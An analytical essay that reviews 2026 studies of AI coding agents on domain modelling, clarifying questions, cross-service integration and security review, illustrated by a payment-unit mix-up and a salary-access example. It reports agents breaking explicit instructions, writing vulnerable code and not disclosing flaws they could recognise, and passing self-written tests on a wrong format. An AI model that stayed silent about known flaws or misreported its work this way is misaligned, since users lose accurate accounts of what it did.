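Language models are fairly good at extracting a domain model from a text that already contains the rules. Seibert (2026), in *Towards Standardized Evaluation in Automated Domain Modeling*, collected 53 descriptions of businesses and other organisations, each paired with a reference diagram of the main concepts, their attributes and the relationships between them. Two language models, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2, drew diagrams from the descriptions. An F1 score measures how well each diagram matches the reference, with 1 meaning that it includes everything in the reference and nothing else. On the 45 descriptions in the larger set, the best scores were between 0.70 and 0.78, depending on the type of element. On the other eight, they were between 0.65 and 0.69. An older program based on fixed grammatical rules scored 0.35 to 0.45 on the larger set.

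These scores probably understate what current models can do, because Seibert turned off both models' reasoning mode. The automatic scoring also agreed only moderately with human experts, and different diagrams of the same business can both be reasonable. But the task leaves out much of the difficulty. One description of a medical test booking system includes the rule that a patient who cancels within 24 hours pays a fee. Somebody had already found that rule and written it down, and the score doesn't measure whether the model preserved it.

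In *Automating Domain-Driven Design*, Eisenreich, Jusic and Wagner (2026) tried the whole method at FTAPI, a German company that sells software for secure file transfer. They gave Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 the written requirements for two products and took each model through five steps, from a glossary to a technical architecture. An FTAPI expert answered questions the models generated along the way. Three of the company's architecture experts then judged the results. For one product, they could compare the results with a design FTAPI had already made without AI.

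The experts found the glossaries very valuable, though some terms were too generic. The simulated event storming captured the main business events and produced good questions, but it missed edge cases and technical events that one expert said "we deal with constantly in operations". The proposed contexts were often too small, partly because the researchers' prompt had encouraged small ones. For example, Claude separated user identity from access control, which the experts thought belonged together, though they liked its separate context for encryption. By the fourth step, small errors seemed to have accumulated. The aggregates for the existing product fitted it poorly, and the technical architecture was of little use.

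Newer models would probably do better on the later steps, but the written requirements may never have mentioned the missing operational events. A more capable model can guess that such events exist, but somebody at FTAPI still needs to confirm what happens.

### Whether agents ask the right questions

Several benchmarks from 2026 remove information from a task and give the agent somebody to ask. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks, each with three to five places where information was missing, ambiguous or conflicting. On the 150 software tasks, four models released by early 2026 solved 67% to 85% within three attempts when they had full information, but 1% to 9% when they had to judge for themselves what to ask a simulated colleague.

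That fall is so steep partly because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass it. In ordinary work, a wrong guess about one detail may do little harm. The models asked about only 24% to 36% of the gaps in the software tasks, which is a more useful finding than the fall itself. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with rewards for well-aimed questions. Its questions and pass rate both improved, so some of this weakness may disappear with training.

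CONTRA is a method for identifying important questions. The model lists many possible questions, with two plausible answers to each, and discards any that are irrelevant or already answered in the request. For each remaining question, it writes three programs per answer, runs all six on the same inputs, and keeps the question only if the two groups reliably produce different results. In the shop example, programs that share the discount would return €33.33 and programs that refund the list price would return €40, so the model would keep the refund question. On a benchmark of short programming tasks, GPT-5.5 asked 15% of the key questions when Fang and colleagues prompted it directly and 37% with CONTRA. They limited the model to five questions per task and set its reasoning level to low, so these figures don't show its best possible performance.

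*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the most realistic of these tests, uses larger projects and newer models. It adapts 100 jobs from the freelancing site Upwork that each originally paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, can question a simulated client without limit, and then builds the software alone. GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, with 67% of projects passing every acceptance test. Claude Opus 5 scored 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60%. A single failed test fails the whole project, but Astra met 88.5% of the individual requirements.

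Li and colleagues also varied what two cheaper models could find out. The table shows the share of projects that passed.

| Information available to the agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete request, no questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions at any time during coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions first closed 62% of the gap between no answers and complete requirements for Luna, and 52% for Flash. Much of the remaining gap came from information the agents never obtained. In typical conversations, the nine models fully uncovered only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, even though they were instructed to ask about missing details.

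The poor results for questions during coding are surprising, because some gaps appear only once work has begun. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in a set of database tasks when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the written request. The two findings are compatible, since agents in SWE-Clar could inspect the existing files before asking anything. Li and colleagues suggest that agents that ask while coding may confuse earlier assumptions with the client's later answers. They tested only two models this way, but for now it is sensible to let the agent explore first, then ask, and only then write code.

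All three benchmarks have a correct answer to every question that matters. The simulated client in SWE-Clar has the complete requirements, and each gap in HiL-Bench has a single resolution. The scores therefore cover only cases where somebody already knows the answer. They don't measure whether an agent can recognise that a question is undecided, or find the person entitled to decide it.

### Misunderstandings in real sessions

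In real work, coding agents sometimes misread what developers want. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from public repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. They used a model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. In 27% of these episodes, the agent had misread the developer's intent. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning numbered pages, but the agent took it to mean infinite scrolling.

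In 44% of those misreadings, or about 12% of all episodes, the developer's request had left out something important. In a larger group, 38% of all episodes, the agent broke an explicit instruction, a failure that more knowledge of the business would not prevent. The number of episodes per developer message fell over time, but the share that came from misread intent showed no clear trend once Tang and colleagues looked separately at agents inside code editors and agents on the command line.

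The logs seldom record how an episode ended. In 91% of the cases where they do, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. In 3%, it noticed the problem unprompted. Wang and colleagues call the resulting cycle a "clarification spiral", in which the agent starts work on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and explains further, and a new misunderstanding appears.

Tang and colleagues could count only misunderstandings that a developer noticed and complained about. A developer who had never thought about discounts and returns would accept a €40 refund without comment, and the session would look like a success. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often agents get business rules wrong when the person directing them doesn't know the rules.

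### How much of the expert's work agents can take over

Supporters of wider delegation can fairly reply that agents don't need to know the business in advance if they can learn it as they work. Agents can read contracts, support tickets and old code faster than any analyst, and they can interview people cheaply. In SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna's questions and coding together cost about ten cents per project, and the questions raised its pass rate from 6% to 49%.

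An agent can also build a rough version for people to react to. The finance manager may have no opinion about discount allocation when asked about it, but object immediately to a screen that offers €40 for an item the customer got at a discount. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with 75 tasks in which a simulated user made a vague request, inspected the agent's work and revealed further requirements one at a time. The best models' first plans covered more than 80% of the user's goals, though the model that graded the plans may have scored them too high. After feedback on the code, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 addressed more than 90% of the goals on average.

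Opus 4.8 solved 51% of the tasks when it had all the requirements at the start, but only 27% when they emerged gradually. GPT-5.5 fell from 48% to 25%. But misinterpretations and bad assumptions made up only about 14% of the causes that Raghavendra and colleagues identified in failed attempts. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements accounted for about a third each. Better models could fix both without a business expert's help, so these results are stronger evidence that agents are unreliable than that the need for people will last.

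Prototypes are limited too, because they expose only the cases somebody tries. If the finance manager tests the refund screen with an order that had no discount, all three rules give €40 and nobody asks which rule is right. An agent could choose better examples by comparing rival programs, as CONTRA does, but only for questions it has already thought of.

None of these studies measured how many hours of expert time agents save. For written rules, an agent can probably do most of the searching, summarising and drafting, leaving the expert to correct the result. For rules in people's heads, it can prepare the questions and write up the answers, but the expert still has to give those answers and make sure they are right. SWE-Clar used a second model, which a real client usually doesn't have, to check the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them. The checker sent back 561 of 4,418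 replies, and more than half of those contained an error.

When a business rule is undecided, an agent can do all the preparation and leave the decision to a manager. It can notice that the offer doesn't cover returns, work out the three refunds, estimate what each would cost over a year and send the comparison to the right manager. That might reduce a long meeting to a few minutes. The manager could also let the agent settle minor points alone, such as where to put a leftover cent, much as programmers have always done. But if the agent also settles the refund rule without asking, the shop may not find out which policy it has adopted until a customer complains.

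## Integration: fitting a change into existing systems

An agent can get every business rule right and still break something, because most company software consists of several programs that depend on one another. An online shop may run separate services for payments, orders, stock and accounts, each with its own repository and tests. Each service relies on details of the others, and often nobody has written those details down.

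### How a correct change breaks something else

Programs that read messages from a service come to depend on whatever those messages contain. Services may also share data. For example, if a payment service starts storing refunds as negative payments, its own pages can keep working while a sales report that adds up the same column shows a lower total.

A change can also affect the order and timing of messages between systems. A warehouse program may depend on the payment message arriving before the order message, which may no longer happen once someone makes the order service faster. Some changes work only with new data and fail on records from five years ago. Others are too slow when there is a lot of data. For example, looking up each customer separately works for ten test orders but can overload the database with a million.

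Old code causes a different problem, because the developer who knew the reason for a line may have left. For example, a billing program might add a day to every due date because one bank settles payments overnight. An agent asked to tidy the program might treat the extra day as a mistake and remove it.

### The payment that shrank

Suppose the payment service sends the accounts service a message after each payment, with the amount in cents. For a payment of €1,250.00, it sends 125000. The accounts service divides this by 100 and records €1,250.00. An employee asks an agent to make the payment service use euros throughout. The agent changes the calculations, the message and the tests, so the payment service now sends 1250. The accounts service still divides by 100, so it records €12.50.

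Both repositories' tests pass because neither set sends a real message from one service to the other. The payment tests now expect 1250. The accounts tests use a sample message containing 125000, which a developer saved two years ago and the accounts code still handles correctly. A reviewer who reads only the payment diff will see a tidy, consistent change. Nothing crashes in production either, since 1250 is a valid number and €12.50 is a believable payment.

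Changing both services doesn't fully solve the problem, because the company can't release them at exactly the same moment. The table shows what the accounts service records for each combination of versions.

| | Accounts service expects cents | Accounts service expects euros |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service sends cents (125000) | €1,250.00 | €125,000.00 |
| Payment service sends euros (1250) | €12.50 | €1,250.00 |

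Messages may also wait in a queue during the release, and the accounts service cannot determine the unit from a bare 1250. A safer method is to add a second field, such as "amount_eur", and keep the old one until every program that reads it has switched. But somebody has to know what all those programs are before removing the old field.

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a similar mistake. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), one program reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, but the navigators' software read the figures as newton seconds, so it underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45. The orbiter reached Mars about 170 kilometres lower than planned. The interface specification required metric units, but NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) adds that neither the programmers nor the testers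 used it properly, and that investigators found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing. A written specification is therefore not enough without a check that the software follows it.

### Checks that cross the boundary

A contract test checks whether the messages one program sends match what another needs, without running the two together. The *Introduction* to Pact, a testing tool, describes a version in which the receiving program's developers write tests that specify what they expect to receive. Pact records those expectations as a contract, and the sending program's build checks its real output against them. If the accounts developers had specified that a payment of €1,250.00 arrives as 125000, the payment service's build would have failed as soon as the agent changed the unit.

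The contract has to cover the right detail, though. Pact also lets developers check only the type of a value. In Pact's example, a test accepts any whole number as an alligator's age. If the accounts developers had used that option for the amount, 1250 would have passed. A sample amount that wasn't in whole euros would have helped, because the new version would send €1,250.50 as 1250.5, which isn't a whole number. Pact's guidance to make assertions only about things that would affect the developers' program if they changed is sensible, but somebody has to realise that the unit is one of those things.

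An end-to-end test would also catch the fault, without needing a contract, if it made a payment and then checked what the accounts service had recorded.

To ask for either check, a person must know that the accounts service reads the payment message and that a wrong amount would matter. A company can reduce its dependence on that knowledge with a general rule, such as requiring every service to register a contract before it reads another's messages. An expert then makes the decision once, and the merge gate applies it to every later change, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. Programs that read messages without a contract remain unprotected. A British government developer guide, *Pact Testing*, points out that without contract tests, developers can remove a field from a response without knowing that another program needs it. For example, a spreadsheet that a finance employee fills from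 the payment messages every night probably has no tests.

Contract tests also take work to adopt. Circular dependencies were the most complex problem for developers of the British government's payment service, according to *Lessons learnt using contract testing in GOV.UK Pay* (2019). The developers sometimes had to change and rebuild the sending program before the reading program's build could succeed.

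### How agents do across several repositories

Two benchmarks from late 2026 measure whether agents can make changes that span repositories. The earlier one, *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), contains 120 real features and bug fixes from open-source projects, each requiring changes in two or three repositories. The best of seven combinations of model and tool, GPT-5.6-sol in OpenAI's Codex CLI, completed 42.5% of the tasks. It got at least one repository right in 83% of them, so a company that checked each repository separately would have judged the agent much more favorably.

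In 59% of that agent's failures, it changed every repository that needed changing but got something wrong. In 38%, it missed part of the work. In one case, when asked to add the same tracing policy to the Go, Python and Ruby versions of a library by Sentry, a maker of error-monitoring software, it treated the Go version as the target and left the other two unchanged.

One failure resembles the payment example, except that the two sides matched. The agent had to change how two programs exchange information about software errors. It made both programs use plain text instead of the structured record the task required. Its local tests passed because they relied on the same wrong format, but the receiving program failed five of six hidden tests. A contract test between the two programs would also have passed if the agent had written the contract.

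*CrossSWE* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 171 tasks that require coordinated changes to more than one repository. To confirm this, the researchers ran each task's tests on every combination of old and new repositories and kept the task only if every partial set of changes failed. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, completing 58.5% of the tasks. Incompatibility between repositories was the main cause in 44% of its failures, though that category includes failed builds, which ordinary CI would report.

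Coordinating changes across repositories may not be the main difficulty. When Chen and colleagues split the two-repository tasks so that the agent had to change only one side, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose only to 64.6%, so most of what it had failed at was apparently hard even without the need to coordinate.

Some integrations clearly succeeded. In WideSWE, Claude Opus 5 made one program compress its requests and another accept them, and checked that compressed and uncompressed requests gave the same result. In a task about timeouts, the agent made the newer sender stop sending zero values but let the receiver continue to accept them from old senders. The payment change included no such protection for existing users.

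Neither benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which did well in the studies of domain modelling, so current agents can probably do better than these results. But both benchmarks provided the agent with a complete written request and the relevant repositories. In a company, finding out that the accounts repository is relevant may be most of the work.

### What reviewers add from outside the diff

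Human reviewers are valuable partly because they know the system around a change. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured one visible sign of this knowledge by using a program to search 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests, from 2,034 public repositories, for names of existing code that the pull request didn't touch. One reviewer wrote only "Use rootedParentOf util function", which pointed the agent to a function in another file.

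About 6.5% of the comments contained such a name, and these names were more common in larger repositories. For each tenfold increase in the number of code files, the odds that a comment named outside code were 1.35 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 1.59), which would raise a rate of 6% to about 8%. Most of the increase occurred below about 3,000 files. Above that size, the data were too imprecise to show whether it continued.

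Comments on people's pull requests showed a similar rise, so the rise for agents may not mean that they lose track of large codebases. In the 1,845 repositories with both kinds of pull request, the odds rose by a factor of 1.41 per tenfold increase for people and 1.40 for agents. In Farrag's preplanned comparison, which also adjusted for differences between repositories, the rise was slightly steeper for agents, but the difference was just within the range set beforehand as negligible. It was no longer detectable when Farrag compared pull requests from the same repository and month.

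The rise may occur because larger repositories contain more code for a reviewer to mention, or because contributors of every kind see a smaller part of them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The program missed more than half of the references in a validation sample, so the true share is probably higher than 6.5%. The study also wouldn't have counted a comment such as "the accounts team needs this in cents", because it names no code. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat missing context as a problem unique to agents.

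Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured integration friction mainly as the time from when a pull request was opened to when it was merged or closed. Across 280 public repositories, the variance in this time between repositories was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people. In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, an agent's pull request took about 2.8 times as long as was typical for agents, and a person's took about 2.2 times as long as was typical for people. Rejections followed the same pattern, but Russo did not detect it in the number of review rounds or comments.

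Codebase size and age explained almost none of the variation in agents' waiting times. This doesn't contradict Farrag, since a reviewer can mention existing code without delaying a merge, but it suggests that codebase size is a poor guide to how hard the work is for agents. Russo could not identify the cause of the variation. The size of agents' pull requests also varied more between repositories, and authors determine that size before any review, so part of the difference may come from how people used the agents. The data end in July 2025, and waiting time is a weak measure of whether a change fitted the system, since more than half of the agents' merged pull requests were merged within six minutes. A company shouldn't assume that results from a trial in one repository will hold in the next.

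### Rewriting what already exists

An agent can also fit a change badly without breaking anything, by writing new code for something the system already does. If the shop has two functions that convert cents to euros, a developer who fixes a rounding error in one may leave it in the other.

In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 sequences of five related tasks in established Python libraries. The agent began each task in a new session, but its earlier code stayed in the repository. A reference solution showed which existing functions the agent could have used.

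On average, agents read 84% of the relevant library functions in the first task and 35% in the fifth. They also reused fewer of their own earlier functions, although they nearly always opened that code. By the fifth task, 51% of the sequences contained a rewritten copy of existing logic, up from 14% after the first. Test pass rates hardly changed, so a company that checked only its test results would not have noticed these changes.

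Giving agents more information didn't always increase reuse. With one model, Qwen3.7-plus, agents reused 30% of their own earlier functions when the task description left them out, and 29% when it included their full source code. A short list of the functions and what they did raised reuse to 68%. Unlike the source code, the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain part of the gain. With the list, the agents also read less of the rest of the library.

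Ma and colleagues did not compare the models with human developers, who also duplicate code. Their study covers only five libraries and did not use the strongest models available. Much of this problem looks solvable with better instructions and tools, such as a duplicate-code check. The same is probably true of duplicated work. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), 23% of 600 rejected agent pull requests repeated a change that another pull request already contained. An agent could often find the existing change by searching first.

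### Architectural decisions and automatic rules

Architecture means the decisions that shape a whole system, such as which service owns which data and which parts may depend on which. Suppose an agent fixes the payment mix-up by letting the accounts service read the payment database directly. The amounts are right again, and every test passes because the change hasn't broken anything yet. Eight months later, the payment team wants to reorganise its database and can't do so without breaking the accounts service.

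An article from the consultancy Thoughtworks, *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025), calls such faults the most insidious because teams may not notice them for weeks or months. The writer, who had more than 20 years of programming experience, found that experience mattered most with these faults. The agents of March 2025 were much weaker than today's, but the delay comes from the kind of decision, not from the model. The delay also makes the problem hard to study, because a benchmark that ends when the tests pass can't measure how hard the system will be to change next year.

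Companies can turn some architectural decisions into automatic rules. A CI check could reject any code in the accounts service that connects to the payment database. Another could require every amount of money to carry its currency and unit, which would have prevented the original fault or at least made it obvious. Decisions about layers and permitted dependencies suit this approach well. Farrag notes that practitioners nonetheless often check architecture informally, partly because it takes effort to map code to the parts of the intended design. Agents could probably do much of that mapping now.

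Written instructions are a weaker safeguard than a check in the merge gate, which runs whether or not the agent follows instructions. The Thoughtworks writer found that custom rules reduced some problems, but that agents did not follow them reliably, especially in long sessions.

Someone still has to choose the rules that automated checks enforce. A check can enforce a boundary between payments and accounts, but it can't determine whether the boundary is in the right place or when to make an exception. Those decisions depend on the changes the company expects, such as selling in a second currency or handing its payments to an outside firm.

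### Old systems and private code

When agents move an old system to new technology, differential tests can do much of the checking by running the same inputs through both versions and comparing the outputs. If a shop replaced its accounts program and ran a year of real payments through the old and new versions, a mix-up between cents and euros would show up in the first few records. Agents can make a change, rerun the comparison and repeat until the differences disappear, with little human help.

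The comparison can miss behaviour that somebody relies on. For example, a bank may collect its file at six in the morning and rely on the old program having finished by then. A sample of payments that covers only the spring can also miss year-end routines. In WideSWE, an agent moved part of the web framework Symfony to a new component and let that component's own error types through. Existing programs expected Symfony's error types, so the change broke them even though the new component worked correctly.

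Results from private codebases are mixed. The best agent in Specific Labs' small test failed most of its attempts. The Claude Code team's falling revert rate is a success, but its codebase has unusually thorough checks and the team knows the agent well. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck has shifted from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells debugging tools, so it has a commercial interest in that finding.

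### What more access would solve

Many integration failures happen because the agent didn't read information that was available to it. These should become rarer as agents search more repositories. Wang and colleagues compared giving one agent access to all of a task's repositories with running agents separately on each one. In a task for the automation tool Ansible, the agent that could see both repositories read the other program's data model and used the right table and field names, while the agent that could see only one guessed the names and got them wrong.

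Across 89 tasks, however, the shared view raised the success rate only from 36% to 40%. The rate rose from 32% to 43% on new features, but on bug fixes it was 34% with the shared view and 45% with separate runs. Agents with a narrower job were less likely to forget part of it. Access to more code is useful, but agents also have to pick out what matters and finish the work, and better models may well improve at both.

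Some facts are in no repository but can be found in the running system. The message queue's settings may list every program that subscribes to payment messages, and database logs can show which programs read a table. An agent with permission to read these settings and logs could find these programs more reliably than an engineer relying on memory. This is a strong reason not to assume that integration will always need an expert with years of experience of the system.

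Logs record what programs do, but not what people have promised or why. They may show that an outside accountant downloads the payment file each quarter, but not that the finance director agreed to keep its format unchanged until the audit ends. They also won't show why the billing program adds an extra day if the bank asked for it only in a phone call. An agent can notice the odd line and ask about it instead of deleting it, but someone has to know the answer or call the bank.

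## Security review: finding flaws and deciding what to trust

In a security review, a company checks whether someone could misuse a system, even if every feature works. Ordinary tests reveal little about this because they mostly cover what honest customers do. The review consists of four jobs that need different information, and AI is much better at some than at others.

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | How well machines do it |
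|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws of known kinds | The code and a way to run it | Reports, ideally with an input that triggers each flaw | Very well |
| Finding faults in permissions and business logic | The code and the company's rules about who may do what | Requests that the system allows but the rules forbid | Unevenly, and worst when nobody has written the rule down |
| Threat modelling: deciding what the system must withstand and whom it trusts | A description of the system, its data, its users and its likely attackers | Security requirements | They can draft, but they rarely act on requirements that nobody states |
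| Accepting the risk that remains | Unfixed flaws, the harm each could do and the cost of fixing it | A decision to fix, wait, switch something off or live with the flaw | They can prepare estimates, but somebody else bears the loss |

### How often AI-written code is vulnerable

Agents still write a lot of insecure code when nobody mentions security. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. For each task, the researchers removed the code that had contained the vulnerability and described what the missing code should do, without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the agent's replacement worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it. Five of the six models produced working code on about 90% of the tasks, but the best model, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working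 and secure on only 25.1%, and the worst on 16.4%.

These figures don't mean that three-quarters of ordinary changes are dangerous, because the researchers favoured difficult cases and every task covered code that a programmer had already got wrong once. Each model had one attempt, with no review afterwards. Several of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, which makes one of the six models and used it to help write the tasks, though that model ranked in the middle. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from the SecureVibeBench benchmark, where the best pairing of agent and model produced correct and secure code on 23.8% of 105 tasks in C and C++.

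*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), a study from Ruhr University Bochum, is a better guide to the trend. It compared 32 models from seven families on 119 short functions, with 100 attempts at each. In every family, the newest flagship wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. For OpenAI, the share of attempts that worked but failed a security test fell from about 30% with GPT-4o to 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For Google, it barely changed, from about 31% to 28%. The share of attempts in which Google's flagships wrote working code rose from 69% to 94%, but the share that was both working and secure rose by only about the same amount.

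Some upgrades brought back old weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weakness types the researchers examined most closely. A company should therefore rerun its security checks whenever it changes models. The researchers did not test Claude, and neither they nor Wu and colleagues tested the GPT-6 models.

Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-6 Astra, the same tasks in two versions of real C and C++ projects. Similar code elsewhere in the project followed a safe pattern in one version and an unsafe pattern in the other. On average, the share of secure results was 35 percentage points lower in the unsafe version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share fell from 91% to 42%. The study used only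 20 pairs of tasks, but the drop appeared with every model. Telling agents to follow the project's style made the drop worse. That is awkward for companies, because METR's maintainers gave ignoring a project's conventions as one reason for rejecting agents' changes.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the models whether the vulnerable code they had just written contained any bugs, the models identified the flaw in 70% of cases on average. They seldom mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in about 12% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A company could catch many such flaws without involving a person by adding a security check after the agent finishes. Mentioning security in the request is even easier. In a rerun of Wu and colleagues' benchmark, one extra sentence raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 25% to 46%.

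### How good models have become at finding flaws

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access through its Project Glasswing programme so they could repair important software. By early June, these partners had reported more than 10,000 findings, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026).

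Anthropic sells Claude Mythos Preview, and its partners received early access and credits, so outside reviews matter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from exploiting one. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute also judged it a step up from earlier models.

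The gain in finding flaws was harder to measure. In April, 21 notable organisations disclosed 142% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 baseline, and in May they disclosed 262% more. However, Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits, so some of the rise may have come from searching more, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than the AI tools the project had already used. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better.

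*Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes a later, more impressive case. The maintainer of radare2, a program for analysing software, had already used an OpenAI service and fixed everything it found. In October 2026, the maintainer signed the project up for Anthropic's free scanner. Two weeks later, 372 reports arrived with steps to reproduce each problem, and the maintainer spotted no false alarms among them. The earlier AI search clearly hadn't found all the flaws in radare2, even if AI searches may have done so in curl.

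Less specialised models are also good at finding standard kinds of flaw. In the academic study *ABSENTIA*, Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) used a tool to direct a model through an application's code. With Claude Sonnet 5, the tool found 95% of the injection flaws in a standard set of Python programs and wrongly flagged 14% of the safe cases. An injection flaw lets text from a user alter a command or query.

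### Why line-by-line security reading has lost value

Tools do so well on known kinds of flaw partly because the rule for what counts as a failure is the same in every program. No program should crash and corrupt its memory when it opens a damaged picture, and no download page should let users download the server's password file. A tool can therefore search for these flaws without knowing anything about the business. If it also supplies an input that triggers the flaw, an engineer can confirm the report by running the program on that input.

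A person who reads a diff for ten minutes can't match an AI scan. Mythos Preview found subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software, where many capable people had presumably looked. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, reported that current models did a year's worth of its security testing in under three weeks. The company has products to sell and may be overstating the gain, but even a much smaller one would make routine human reading for these flaws hard to justify. Neither a clean scan nor a clean human review proves that the code is safe.

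The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, still advises companies never to deploy AI-written code without human review. That rule is becoming hard to defend on security grounds alone for known kinds of flaw, though a company may want a person to approve the code for accountability. The rule makes more sense for code that controls access, because the correct behaviour differs between companies.

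### When the policy makes the flaw

Suppose a company asks an agent to add salaries to its staff directory so that managers can look them up. The agent's code shows salaries only to logged-in users with the role of manager, and nobody can get around this check by altering the request. But the code lets any manager see any employee's salary, so the warehouse manager can look up the salary of an analyst in the finance department.

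| Request | What the code does | If managers may see everyone's pay | If managers may see only their own team's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse manager looks up a warehouse worker | Shows the salary | Correct | Correct |
| Warehouse manager looks up a finance analyst | Shows the salary | Correct | Flaw |
| Warehouse worker looks up a colleague | Refuses | Correct | Correct |

A program that lets any manager see everyone's pay is acceptable at one company and a leak at another. An injection scanner would find nothing, because no unsafe text reaches the database. A scanner for missing permission checks would also find nothing, because the program has one. The agent's tests would pass too, since they would be written to allow any manager access.

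Once somebody states the policy, the code needs only one more condition, which checks that the employee reports to the person asking. An agent can add it in seconds and write a test for every row of the table. Human resources then has to say whether a manager's own manager may see the salary, and what happens when somebody covers for a colleague on leave.

An AI reviewer can still find some of these flaws. If the same system lets managers read appraisals only for their own team, the difference is a good reason to question the salary page. Duarte and colleagues built their tool around this kind of inference. It lists every route, or type of request, that the application accepts, infers from the surrounding code what each one should guarantee, and looks for a request that would break the guarantee. It found 19 of 30 published access flaws from 25 open-source applications. Two standard scanners,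 CodeQL and Semgrep, found none. An agent that used the same model but searched without a set procedure found three, and usually stopped long before it ran out of turns.

A search that covers every route is therefore valuable, and the median cost of $44 per run is trivial for most companies. But the tool produced an average of 77 reports per application, and many were not confirmed when checked. An AI checker confirmed about half of the reports it sampled, and a human security reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample. Somebody who knows the application therefore has to work out which reports are real. The main tests used MiniMax-2.5, a fairly weak model. Claude Sonnet 5 did somewhat better, reporting 22 of the 27 flaws whose routes the tool had located, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5.

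*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, with 132 real flaws in business logic. The researchers disguised each application so that models couldn't recall its published flaws, and gave agents 20 minutes and $5 per attempt. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, found the target flaw in 23% of attempts. That figure understates what the agents found, because other genuine flaws didn't count. Extra time and money helped little on a sample of the hardest cases. GPT-6 Astra's score is unknown because its provider's safeguards blocked every attempt.

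The most common reason for failure was not working out who should be prevented from doing what. It accounted for 35% of failures overall and 59% of Opus 4.8's. This is only weak evidence of a pattern, because the main test covered just six models, but it is what we would expect if better models make fewer technical mistakes, so that more of their remaining failures involve rules they can't see.

Companies can also block forbidden requests while the system is running. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that reads who owns each record from the application's database. In the paper's tests, it stopped every attack and raised few false alarms. How well it works depends on how accurately it reconstructs the permission policy. In the salary case, the database would show who manages whom, but not whether that relationship should limit who sees pay.

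Mistakes of this kind can do lasting harm. Duarte and colleagues describe an access flaw in OpenReview, a site that runs peer review for research conferences. In November 2025, the flaw exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. People who obtained the data then harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers could reassign the submissions but couldn't make the reviewers anonymous again.

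### Deciding what the system must withstand

In threat modelling, a company tries to state such policies before anybody breaks them. The online shop's team might start with the courier, whose software needs delivery addresses, and decide whether someone who takes over the courier's account should be able to see every customer's address or only those on today's parcels. The team might also decide whether one warehouse employee should be able to redirect an expensive order alone. Tighter limits cost money and slow people down, so these decisions depend on how much trouble the shop is willing to accept.

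The studies above offer only indirect evidence of how well agents do this. Wu and colleagues grouped their results by type of weakness. Across the six models, 34% of attempts on memory-safety tasks produced working, secure code, because careful programmers check memory bounds anyway. The figure was 0.7% on tasks where the code had to withhold sensitive information and 2.4% on tasks where a server had to refuse to contact certain addresses. An agent can't tell from a functional specification which internal systems a server should never contact. The reminder to write secure code barely helped with these last two types.

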